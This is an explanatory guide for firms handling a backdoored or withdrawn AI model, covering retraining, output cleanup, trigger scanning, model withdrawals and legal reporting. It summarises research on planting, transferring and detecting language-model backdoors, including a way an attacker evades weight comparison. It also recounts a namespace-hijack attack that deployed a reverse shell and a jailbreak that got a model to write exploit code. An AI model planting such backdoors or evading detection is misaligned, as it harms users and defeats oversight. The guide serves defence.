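*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem after further training of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the old adapter to the base model's update gave 35.6% accuracy at sorting news posts by topic. Adjusting the strength of each raised accuracy to 77.2%, so the adapter still contained useful knowledge, but recovering it required testing many combinations of strengths.

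The example firm's support adapter should load on A, because A and B have the same architecture. After testing it, the firm might use it there for a day or two, but retraining is safer. Chen and colleagues propose retraining without the original labels by having the new model learn from the old model's answers. That works for an ordinary upgrade, but here the old model is suspected of being compromised.

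### Subtracting the bad base

A firm that has lost its training data might try arithmetic instead. Let F be the fine-tune, B the bad base and A its clean original. F − B is the change that the firm's own training made, so the firm can add that change to A:

A + (F − B)

This is the same as F − (B − A), which subtracts the difference between the two revisions from the fine-tune. It also removes any improvements in B.

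In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this arithmetic as a way to update models with little compute. They took the change that turned Llama 3.0 8B into a chat model and added it to the plain Llama 3.1 8B. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own chat version. On competition mathematics, the updated model scored 29.9%, well below the 50.3% of Meta's version.

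For a fine-tuning change to transfer well, the two base models have to be close. Lin and colleagues also tested five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school mathematics problems before fine-tuning and 75.5% after direct fine-tuning. Adding the fine-tuning change from the checkpoint just before it instead raised the score from 65.5% to 77.1%, but adding the changes from the two earliest checkpoints lowered it to 19.6% and 17.3%.

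Revisions A and B are probably close enough for the triage model to work well after the subtraction. But these experiments didn't test whether the backdoor would be gone, because none of the models had been tampered with.

Let T = B − A be the attacker's change. Suppose the firm's training changed the weights by D, plus some multiple c of T. The subtraction then gives:

A + (F − B) = A + D + cT

If c is 0, the attacker's change disappears from the sum. If c is positive, part of the change remains, and if c is negative, the subtraction has removed too much. The firm can calculate c as s − 1, where s is the score it used earlier to tell descendants of A from descendants of B.

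A value near 0 is encouraging but doesn't prove that D is harmless. The firm's training started from B, so D may depend on features that the attacker put there. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) presents an image-model backdoor that uses many of the same internal channels as ordinary images. A new model could pick it up from the old one even when the training images were clean. The researchers designed the backdoor to transfer this way, and a simpler one might not.

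The training data is another possible source, because if B labelled some of the tickets, D could include behaviour learned from those labels and carry it into A. *BADTV* (2025) shows that a weight difference can carry a backdoor into the model that receives it. Inspecting F − B may not reveal the problem, because *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that tainted data changed a model's weights in nearly the same way as ordinary fine-tuning.

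*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) offers some evidence for subtraction. It treats a backdoor in a vision model as a separate direction in the weights that can be subtracted, but a firm that relies on this for a language model would be testing the method itself. The shortcut is a reasonable stopgap when the data is gone, and Lin and colleagues also found it a good starting point for further training. But the example firm would be accepting all these doubts to save only part of a short training run.

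### The cost of retraining the triage model

The firm trained the triage model on 8,000 tickets, averaging 1,250 tokens each, and went through them five times. That makes 50 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For 8 billion weights:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

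A server that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes the run in 100 minutes. At $30 an hour, it costs $50.

The firm estimated that retraining would cost $6,000, nearly all of it for people's time. The worst mistake the model can make is to mark an urgent ticket as not urgent. To be 95% confident that the model does this with less than 1% of urgent tickets, the firm has to test it on about 300 of them and find no such mistakes. If one ticket in ten is urgent, staff have to read 3,000 tickets to find 300, which takes 50 hours at a minute each.

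The firm can't test on the 8,000 training tickets, because the model has already learned their answers. It also can't trust the labels that the old triage model produced. Preparing the data, checking the base model and getting approval take another ten hours. At $100 an hour, the 60 hours cost $6,000.

If the model missed one ticket, the firm would have to extend the test to about 470 urgent tickets to reach the same confidence. After two or three misses, it might have to change the settings and train the model again. The second run would cost only another $50, but the people approving the model would have to review the new results.

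Each extra day with the old triage model is expected to do as much harm as the retraining costs, so staff should start labelling test tickets before anyone has cleared A. Since 10 April they have been reading every ticket that the old model marks as not urgent, and they can use those readings as labels.

A company that has many derivatives to rebuild may have to decide which customers come first. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider with 2,000 adapters. Each takes about four hours to retrain on one Nvidia A100 processor, so retraining them all would take 8,000 processor-hours.

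### What to do with the model's outputs

| Output | Rule |
|---|---|
| Text used as training data | Discard it, and retrain whatever learned from it |
| Labels | Recompute them with a clean model, and relabel by hand any used for training or testing |
| Embeddings in search indexes | Recompute the whole index |
| Code | Review it, or rewrite it if that is quicker |
| Past decisions | Run them again on a clean model, and have people review the differences |

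Discarding here means taking something out of use. The firm should still keep a sealed copy as evidence.

**Training text.** The 200,000 replies used to train the firm's classifier could pass on a backdoor even if they look harmless, so filtering out the odd ones may not be enough. In *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models learned from a backdoored model's answers to prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. They then gave the attacker's planted response to 62% of triggered requests, compared with about 10% for models trained on the same prompts without the backdoored model's answers.

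That experiment depended on the trigger appearing in the data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass through distillation. But the support assistant answers messages from the public, so the attacker could have sent it the trigger.

Filtering can also miss subtler influences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was told to love dolphins and then paraphrased unrelated sentences. A copy of the same model trained on the paraphrases became 19 percentage points more likely to name dolphins as its favourite animal, despite strict filtering. The effect was almost as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

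This kind of transfer may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, and usually weakened when the system prompt changed. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made a version that worked between different model families and survived every filter they tried. The risk to the firm's small classifier is probably low, but the firm has little reason to keep the suspect replies because it can retrain the classifier on replies that human staff wrote.

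**Embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a search index finds documents by comparing these lists. Embeddings from different models generally can't be compared, so the firm must replace the whole index, even if it added most of the documents before B arrived. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists reconstructing embeddings among its repairs. The contract-search index covers 40,000 contracts of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 200 million tokens in total. Computing embeddings takes only two operations per weight per token, so the same server finishes in about two and a quarter hours.

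Reviewers should treat code from B as if a stranger had submitted it. They should start with code that handles passwords, payments or outside input, and look for newly added packages. Passing the usual tests is weak evidence that the code is safe, because insecure code often works correctly.

**Decisions.** The old triage model sorted 6,000 tickets before the human check began. The rebuilt model sorts 300 of them differently, and staff read those. They also read a random 300 of the rest, since both models could have made the same mistake. At a minute each, the 600 tickets take ten hours. If a mistake hurt a customer, someone has to correct the outcome as well as the label.

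### Tests before service resumes

A rebuilt model should pass these checks before it goes back into use:

1. The training log shows that the run started from A's commit hash, and no output from B is in the training data.
2. The model does its ordinary work about as well as the old one, and staff have looked at the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
3. No suspected trigger changes its behaviour.
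4. Every format the firm will use, including the 4-bit copy, passes the same tests.
5. Someone who didn't do the rebuilding approves the results.

The firm has to test the models it makes from A as well as A itself, because fine-tuning can bring out a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the backdoors barely worked until fine-tuning taught the models the chat format that the trigger relied on.

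The firm found no trigger when it scanned B by itself, but it also has A, and comparing the two is a better option. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the clean models they came from. Its best method used the weight differences to rank tokens, and a token naming the backdoor was in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the exact trigger in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors, but missed some triggers that the attacker had tried to hide.

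These results are promising but come from small sets of models. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that an attacker could defeat the weight comparison by reordering the model's hidden units, although methods that compare internal activity or outputs still worked. When the attacker instead trained the model to evade those methods, the weight comparison still worked. The firm should use both approaches, try the top candidates on B, and keep any that change its answers for testing the rebuilt models.

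The trigger's position in the request also matters. Sumit and colleagues found that backdoored Gemma models responded to a trigger anywhere in a request, while smaller models distilled from them responded only when it came at the end. Some Qwen models responded to almost any meaningless two-letter ending. The firm should put each candidate trigger at the start, middle and end of the same tickets, then repeat the test with meaningless strings of the same length. If those strings have the same effect, the model may just be reacting badly to odd text, or its backdoor may respond to more strings than expected.

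### Going back into service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring. The example firm restores contract search first, on 15 April, with A, the original adapter and a new index. It retrains the triage model the same day and finishes testing on 17 April. The new model then handles 10% of tickets for three days before taking over the rest. The firm makes a new 4-bit copy of this model and tests the copy separately before offering it to the two customers.

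Each day for the first month, staff read 100 randomly chosen tickets that the new model has marked as not urgent. The firm decides in advance to return triage to human staff if the model misses two urgent tickets in a week. It logs the exact model revision with every answer, so that a later problem won't require another search through training records. It also sets an alarm for any machine that tries to load a file on the deny list, since an old backup or a forgotten laptop could still reintroduce B.

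## What if a model is withdrawn but not shown to be malicious?

Sometimes a model disappears from its hub without any report of an attack. Users get the same "404 not found" error whether the publisher deleted the repository or made it private. The cause may be malware, but the publisher may also have skipped a safety test, become involved in a licence dispute, trained the model on unlawful data or stopped maintaining it. An organization with its own copy often has to decide, without knowing the cause, whether to keep using it.

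### What users could learn at the time

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in Asia released a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed it within hours. According to Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. Slashdot adds that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before release. Users therefore learned quickly that the model had not been tested for toxicity, but they did not learn what the test would have shown.

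By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere, 404 Media reported. OctoAI, a company that runs models for customers, was already offering it and published its own toxicity test results. This was sensible, because anyone with a copy of the model can run a missing test.

On 29 August 2024 the company Runway removed its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. The next day it described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* suggests another possible reason. A Stanford report had found links to child abuse images in the model's training data, and a researcher had recently asked Runway why the model was still public. A user who read only Runway's statement would not have learned about the training data,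 which was the best reason to stop using the model.

The removal also affected people who used other models. A developer of the Diffusers library, posting as dn6, explained that the library looked up the settings for related models in Runway's repository. After the removal, this automatic lookup failed unless the user had a cached copy of the repository. Long afterwards, a user posting as aki0327 mistook the error for a licence problem and asked for access in the forum post *License Agreement Error*.

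Ownership of the model had been in doubt before. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records a takedown request from Stability AI, which called Runway's release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Stability AI later withdrew the request.

Microsoft removed another model, the larger version of its speech generator VibeVoice, along with the code on 4 September 2025. It explained a day later that people had used the tool in ways it hadn't intended, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for a volunteer's backup. Microsoft first wrote that it had disabled the code repository until it could rule out such use. Its notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) now says only that it has removed the code, so a withdrawal described as temporary may not end.

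Some removals come with no explanation. Microsoft (2026) announced the image generator Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026, and the model was gone from Hugging Face roughly a week later. M-vdBerg's unofficial copy, *Mage-Flow*, includes file hashes but leaves the space for Microsoft's commit hash blank. A user can check that a download matches M-vdBerg's files, but needs an earlier record to check that those files match Microsoft's.

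It is also hard to infer why a model was withdrawn by looking at what the hub leaves online. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the hub had removed the Xi models under its terms of use but kept very similar ones of Joe Biden. A model's availability on another site doesn't show that nothing is wrong with it either. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users had moved those models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them.

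### Models that run on the provider's servers

A firm that uses a model through its provider's service has no local copy to use if the provider withdraws it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* called this apparently the first time a leading AI company had taken a public model offline on the US government's instructions.

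Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer Gold's questions for *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026), so customers had only Anthropic's account.

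On 30 June, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July after almost 19 days, with a new filter that also blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to another model. A customer who used Fable 5 for programming would have needed to test it again.

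Other withdrawals are narrower or come with notice. Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after the model generated fabricated allegations of sexual misconduct against a US senator, according to OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025). Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still reach Gemma through its API. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports a commercial decision, announced in August 2026, to cut off Cursor, a coding tool, with 12 November as the planned date. Cursor had at least ten weeks to prepare, whereas Fable 5's customers had no notice. A firm needs a tested fallback for withdrawals without notice.

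### Deciding what to do with a local copy

The first-day rule of keeping a vanished model from loading can't apply indefinitely, because nobody may ever explain the removal. The firm can use that day to:

1. Check its copy against the hashes it recorded at adoption, and look for code that could run at load time.
2. Find out who removed the model. Hugging Face's API may show that the hub disabled it, but this doesn't prove an attack, since the hub also considered disabling Runway's repository over the ownership dispute.
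3. See whether the publisher's account and other models are still there.
4. Search for news about the model, including older reports on its training data.
5. Freeze new uses, so that nobody trains another derivative or ships the model to another customer.

What happens next depends on the most likely cause:

| Likely cause | Existing services | New uses |
|---|---|---|
| Security finding | Stop | None |
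| Missing safety tests | Continue if the firm's own tests go well | Freeze until then |
| Misuse by other people | Continue if the firm's safeguards cover that misuse | Allow on the same condition |
| Licence or ownership dispute | Continue while a lawyer checks, unless a court or contract forbids it | Freeze |
| Unlawful training data | Remove, with legal advice | None |
| End of maintenance | Continue, and plan a replacement | Avoid |
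| Unknown | Continue until a fixed date if the files look clean | Freeze |

A licence dispute depends largely on whether the publisher owned what it released. The MIT licence, which covers Mage-Flow, has no clause ending it when the publisher deletes the files. But a publisher can't license someone else's work, so the licence would be little help if Stability AI's complaint about a leak had been right.

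**The cost of removing a model needlessly.** Let R be the cost of replacing the model, W the extra harm from using it until the cause is known, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Removing it now costs R. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless and W + R if it isn't. Removal is cheaper on average if:

p > R / (R + W)

Suppose the example firm also uses a speech-to-text model, unrelated to revision B, to transcribe support calls. On 4 May the model disappears from the hub. Replacing it would cost $9,000, and the firm expects to wait three days for an explanation. If the model's code is stealing credentials, the firm loses $5,000 an hour, so W is $360,000 over the three days. The firm should remove the model if the chance of this is at least 2.4%.

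Engineers then spend two hours checking the files and confirm that they match the ones adopted eight months earlier and contain no code that could run at load time. The remaining worry is bad transcripts, which would cost about $100 an hour. W falls to $7,200 and the threshold rises to 56%, so the firm keeps the service running. Checking the files helped the firm decide more than guessing at the publisher's motives would have.

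Three days later there is still no explanation. The firm gives itself until 4 July to test a replacement, and will stop using the withdrawn model sooner if it learns anything worrying. The formula doesn't apply if keeping the model may be illegal.

### When someone else takes the name

The speech model's publisher had deleted its whole account, which creates a separate danger because Hugging Face makes the names of deleted accounts available again. Someone else can register the name, upload a different model under the old model's name, and wait for programs that still fetch the model by name to download it.

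Unit 42 describes two versions of this attack. If the publisher deletes its account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the name, so users have some warning. If the publisher transfers the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and downloads keep working. An attacker who then registers the old name breaks the redirect, and users receive the attacker's model without interruption.

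The researchers demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can run models directly from Hugging Face. They found models in its catalogue whose authors had deleted their accounts, registered one of the deleted account names, and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, the researchers gained control of the container running the model, although the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gave them the permissions of the service that ran the model.

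Kaggle, a Google site for data scientists, also hosted vulnerable models, and thousands of open-source projects contained vulnerable model names. A firm could therefore receive an attacker's model through a large company's catalogue without contacting Hugging Face directly.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors no longer exist and blocking their deployment. This should stop many attacks, but an attacker might register a missing author's name before the next scan, and the author would then appear to exist. Unit 42 still considered the wider problem unsolved when it published.

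Unit 42 recommends the familiar precautions of requesting an exact revision and keeping a verified copy. If the new repository lacks the requested revision, the download fails, so the firm needs the copy to keep its service running. Unit 42 also recommends searching code, including comments, example notebooks and default settings, for names that someone else could register. The example firm finds its speech model's name in three old scripts and changes them to load the copy in its internal registry.

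Staff may also choose an unsafe replacement. When aki0327 couldn't find Runway's model, another user suggested a repository that supposedly had the same content. It belongs to an organization called stable-diffusion-v1-5, for which Hugging Face listed only one member. Hugging Face also showed 2.36 million downloads for the model. Nothing suggests that the copy is malicious, but neither its name nor its popularity proves that it matches the original. Before using it, a firm should compare its hashes with those of an old copy of Runway's model.

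### When the law reaches models and their derivatives

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them:

- Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The agency had accused it in 2021 of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts.
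- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It settled the case in 2022.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had to delete images from its face-recognition system and anything it had developed from them, under a 2023 settlement. It also had to tell third parties to delete theirs.

None of these companies had downloaded its model from a public hub, so the cases don't establish what an ordinary adopter must do. An order against a model's publisher might not bind the example firm directly, but it could require the publisher to ask the firm to delete its copy. The firm would then need a lawyer and the results of its lineage search. A fine-tune still contains weights learned from the unlawful data, so the firm would struggle to argue that the fine-tune was unaffected. The position of a classifier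 trained only on the model's outputs is less clear. Retraining would have to start from a base model that had never learned from the unlawful data, which might rule out earlier revisions of the same model.

The LAION-5B case shows how slowly a problem in a dataset can reach the models trained on it. LAION, a German nonprofit, published this index of image links and captions, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION took the dataset down immediately after the Stanford report of December 2023. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing more than 2,000 links to suspected child abuse images.

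Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News reported that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the cleaned version but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online for more than eight months after the report, and other people's copies remained after it was taken down. Nobody recalled the models that users had already made from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

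A firm that finds Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its lineage search should stop using the model and anything fine-tuned from it, even though Runway gave a different reason for the removal. If the firm downloaded images through the old LAION links, staff should call a lawyer before anyone opens, copies or deletes the files. The usual advice to copy the evidence does not apply here, because possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries.

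## Who has to be told, and by when?

The people who most urgently need to be told, within hours, are those still using the compromised model or something made from it. Legal deadlines range from a few hours to several weeks, and most depend on what happened because of the model, such as a theft of customer data. A firm that followed only these deadlines could leave customers using a backdoored model for days without breaking any law.

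### The people to tell

Staff need to know which model to stop using and which of its answers to distrust. At the example firm, this includes the people who act on ticket labels, most of whom have never loaded a model. The two customers with the 4-bit copy come next, because only they can switch it off. People whose personal data an attacker may have read usually hear later, once the firm has identified them.

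Revision B's code stole the key to the firm's email service. Until an administrator disabled that key, the attacker could have emailed customers from the firm's account and offered them a "repaired" model. The firm therefore phones both customers at noon on 10 April, using the numbers in their contracts, and tells them to ignore any emailed link to a new model. It sends them a written notice at 16:00.

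The hub needs a report even when the news is already public, because the firm may have evidence that the hub lacks, such as the address to which B sent the stolen data. It is safer to contact the publisher using a phone number or email address found outside the hub than through the publisher's hub account. If an attacker controls that account, as seems to have happened to LiteLLM's maintainer, the attacker will receive the message.

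The firm can't reach other users of B directly, but it can give its findings to the hub and to the security company, which can add them to its public post.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, communications staff write to outsiders, lawyers are accountable for the message, the incident commander advises, and engineers are only informed. That seems a mistake for a notice about a model, because if one character in a hash is wrong, a customer's search for it would fail. An engineer should check the technical details before the notice goes out.

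### What a notice should contain

A useful notice lets readers find the model, judge the danger and act without having to ask for more. This is the example firm's notice in outline:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | Ticket-triage model, 4-bit file of 30 March, with its name, size and SHA-256 hash |
| Origin | Revision B of a public chat model, with the repository's name and the commit hash |
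| What happened | B contained code that stole credentials. A security company also reports a backdoor in its weights |
| What the file could do | Mislabel tickets if a message contains the trigger. The file does not contain the code that stole credentials |
| Signing key | An attacker may have had the firm's key since 20 March |
| Not yet known | The trigger, whether the backdoor survived training and quantization, and whether anyone misused the key |
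| Action | Stop using the file but keep a sealed copy. If stopping is impossible, have a person check every label. Stop trusting the old key |
| Reply needed | By noon on 11 April: did anyone convert the file, pass it on or train anything from it or its labels? |
| Next update | 18:00 on 12 April, even if there is no news |

Customers need the file's hash to find exact copies. With B's name and commit hash, they can check whether someone else also supplied them with B or another model made from it.

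The firm should add that customers don't need to reinstall their systems, and need to replace passwords only if the model or its tools could read them. Otherwise, a customer who has read about B's credential theft might needlessly spend a day replacing them.

The firm also has to word its updates carefully. When the scan on 12 April finds no trigger, the firm still estimates a 32% to 69% chance that B has a backdoor. "We scanned the model and found nothing" would be true, but it would probably persuade both customers to switch the model back on.

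### Notices that software can read

A firm with hundreds of customers can't phone them all, but it can publish an advisory in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard file format that a customer's software can check against the customer's inventory. A CSAF file lists the products concerned, describes each flaw, and can give each product a status for each flaw.

These status statements are called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). The four statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier that declares a product "not affected" should give a reason, for instance that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code.

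The format can identify a model exactly. It has fields for file hashes and for package URLs, a standard way of naming software that has a form for Hugging Face models and can include the commit hash. The firm can also treat the two problems in B separately, which suits the 4-bit copy:

| | Code that steals credentials | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revision B | Affected | Under investigation |
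| 4-bit copy | Not affected, because the file doesn't contain the code | Under investigation |

Descendants are harder to describe because CSAF has no relationship for "fine-tuned from" or "quantized from", though it can record that one product is a component of another or that someone installed the two together. The firm has to list the 4-bit copy as a separate product and explain the link in a note, which a program can't reliably follow. The customer's software also won't find a converted version of the 4-bit copy.

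The standard reasons for a "not affected" status also concern code and access to it. None covers a case where further training probably removed the problem, so the 4-bit copy's backdoor entry may stay "under investigation" until the firm withdraws the file.

Each entry also needs an identifier for the flaw, usually a CVE, but a malicious model may never get a CVE. CSAF accepts an issuer's own number instead, so the hub, the security company and the firm may each use a different number for the same backdoor.

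### Warnings from the hub

It is unclear whether Hugging Face or any other hub warns the owners of derivatives when it removes a base model. A hub could use the base-model field to find and warn them. The warning would reach people who had published a derivative and filled in the field correctly, but not the example firm, which never published its derivatives.

After the July breach, Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly. A reader asked under the announcement whether there was a feed for future security notices and got no reply there. A firm that uses models from the hub should therefore check for news about those models itself.

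### Legal duties in December 2026

The table lists the main reporting rules in the EU and the US. The last column shows whether a compromised model can trigger a reporting duty by itself or only through its consequences.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Model or consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU products) | An exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The model, if the firm supplied it to users |
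| NIS2 (EU essential and important organizations) | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | National response team or authority | Consequences |
| DORA (EU finance) | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of awareness, then 72 hours and one month | Financial supervisor | Consequences |
| GDPR (EU personal data) | A breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people concerned if their risk is high | Consequences |
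| AI Act (EU high-risk AI) | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority | Consequences |
| SEC rules (US listed companies) | A material incident | Four business days after judging it material | The SEC, in a public filing | Consequences |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | A substantial incident | 72 hours, once in force | CISA | Consequences |
| US state breach laws | Theft of certain personal data | Varies by state | Residents, and often state officials | Consequences |

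### The Cyber Resilience Act

The act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, places this duty on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* applies it to "all entities". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a company can become a manufacturer by supplying a product under its own name, even if someone else built it. The example firm probably became one when it shipped the 4-bit copy.

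The act usually doesn't cover software that stays on the supplier's servers. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it applies only to software that users download, install or otherwise receive. The firm's support assistant would therefore not be covered, but the customers' file might be.

Even the file may not count as software, because the act defines software as computer code and weights are only numbers. A file that also contains a chat template, or comes with a program to run it, is easier to class as software. The firm would be safer assuming that the act applies. It should also name the 4-bit copy in any report, since Orrick notes that variants with different components or settings count as separate products.

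B's publisher may have no duty to report. Orrick explains that free open-source software normally falls outside the rules for products on the market, unless the publisher makes money from it in some other way. So the firm that adopted B can't assume that someone further up the supply chain has told the authorities.

The firm must report any vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident. An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems, or if it could weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

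If the firm had shipped revision B with its Python code, it would clearly have had a severe incident to report. It is less clear whether the firm must report the 4-bit copy. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the European Commission's final guidance requires a manufacturer to report an exploited vulnerability in a third-party component only if an attacker has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The firm has no evidence that this happened, and it is only guessing that the backdoor had a 50% chance of surviving in the 4-bit copy.

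The exposed signing key is a better reason to report, because an attacker could use it to sign a malicious model that the customers' systems would accept. However, under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, the reporting period begins only when a manufacturer is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised its product's security. A lawyer could argue that an unused key has not compromised anything yet. The firm should report anyway, because the act allows voluntary reports and a report does not by itself increase the firm's liability.

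**The deadlines.** Suppose these rules had applied in April, and staff realized at 13:00 on 10 April that the attacker could have taken the key. If the firm treated this as a severe incident, its deadlines would be:

- 13:00 on 11 April for an early warning, with little more than the suspected cause and the EU countries where the firm supplied the product
- 13:00 on 13 April for a fuller notification, with a first assessment and the steps that users can take
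- 13 May for the final report, if the firm sent the fuller notification on 13 April.

For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is instead due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that a manufacturer reports only once, through a platform that ENISA set up. The report goes to the response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. A manufacturer with no EU base reports to the team in the country of its authorized representative or, if it has none, the country of its importer, its distributor or most of its users. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it takes too long, the response team may inform them instead.

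The duty applies to products sold before the act and to products the firm no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. A firm that traces its derivatives may therefore find more to report than one that doesn't, but that is a poor reason not to trace them, because customers are at risk either way.

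Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

### Other European rules

NIS2 and DORA may not cover the example firm, but they may cover its customers. If one of its two customers is a bank and the triage model hides urgent fraud reports, the bank may have a major incident, which it would have to report within four hours of classifying it. The bank's 24-hour reporting deadline may run from the firm's phone call, but a late call would still leave the bank with a bigger problem and less time to deal with it.

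The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies if someone gained access to personal data. A stolen database password makes such access likely enough to investigate at once. Suppose the firm finds in the order database's log, at 16:00 on 11 April, that an unknown address used the password to read customer records. The firm would have until 16:00 on 14 April to notify the data protection authority, 27 hours after its second deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it holds the records on behalf of another company, it must tell that company without undue delay.

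The EU has proposed a single entry point for these reports in its wider Digital Omnibus package. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the thresholds and deadlines would still differ, so a firm would have to work out each duty separately.

The AI Act's serious-incident rule concerns harm such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, so a backdoor that has caused no harm wouldn't qualify. The rule applies to high-risk systems. A system that sorts ordinary support tickets is unlikely to count as one, although a system that sorts emergency calls would. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, draft guidance sets deadlines of two days for widespread infringements and critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases.

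It is less clear when the rule starts to apply. The AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027 and places the postponed duties in Chapter III of the act. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The incident rule is in a different chapter, so the delay may not cover it, and a provider of a high-risk system should ask a lawyer before relying on the later dates.

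The recipient can also vary. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive some serious-incident reports. The delay did not cover reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models, but an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to count as one.

### The United States

A listed company must file with the SEC, the US securities regulator, within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The four days don't start when the company discovers a compromised model, but it can't put off the materiality decision indefinitely. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors with security clearance have 72 hours to report cyber incidents to the Department of War.

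CIRCIA, a 2022 law on incidents in critical infrastructure, imposes no reporting duty yet. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions CIRCIA's timelines alongside those of laws already in force, which could mislead a reader. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November. CISA accepts voluntary reports in the meantime.

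The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date and lists significant third-party compromise among the factors that could make an incident reportable. That factor might cover a hijacked model publisher. The details could still change before the rule is published.

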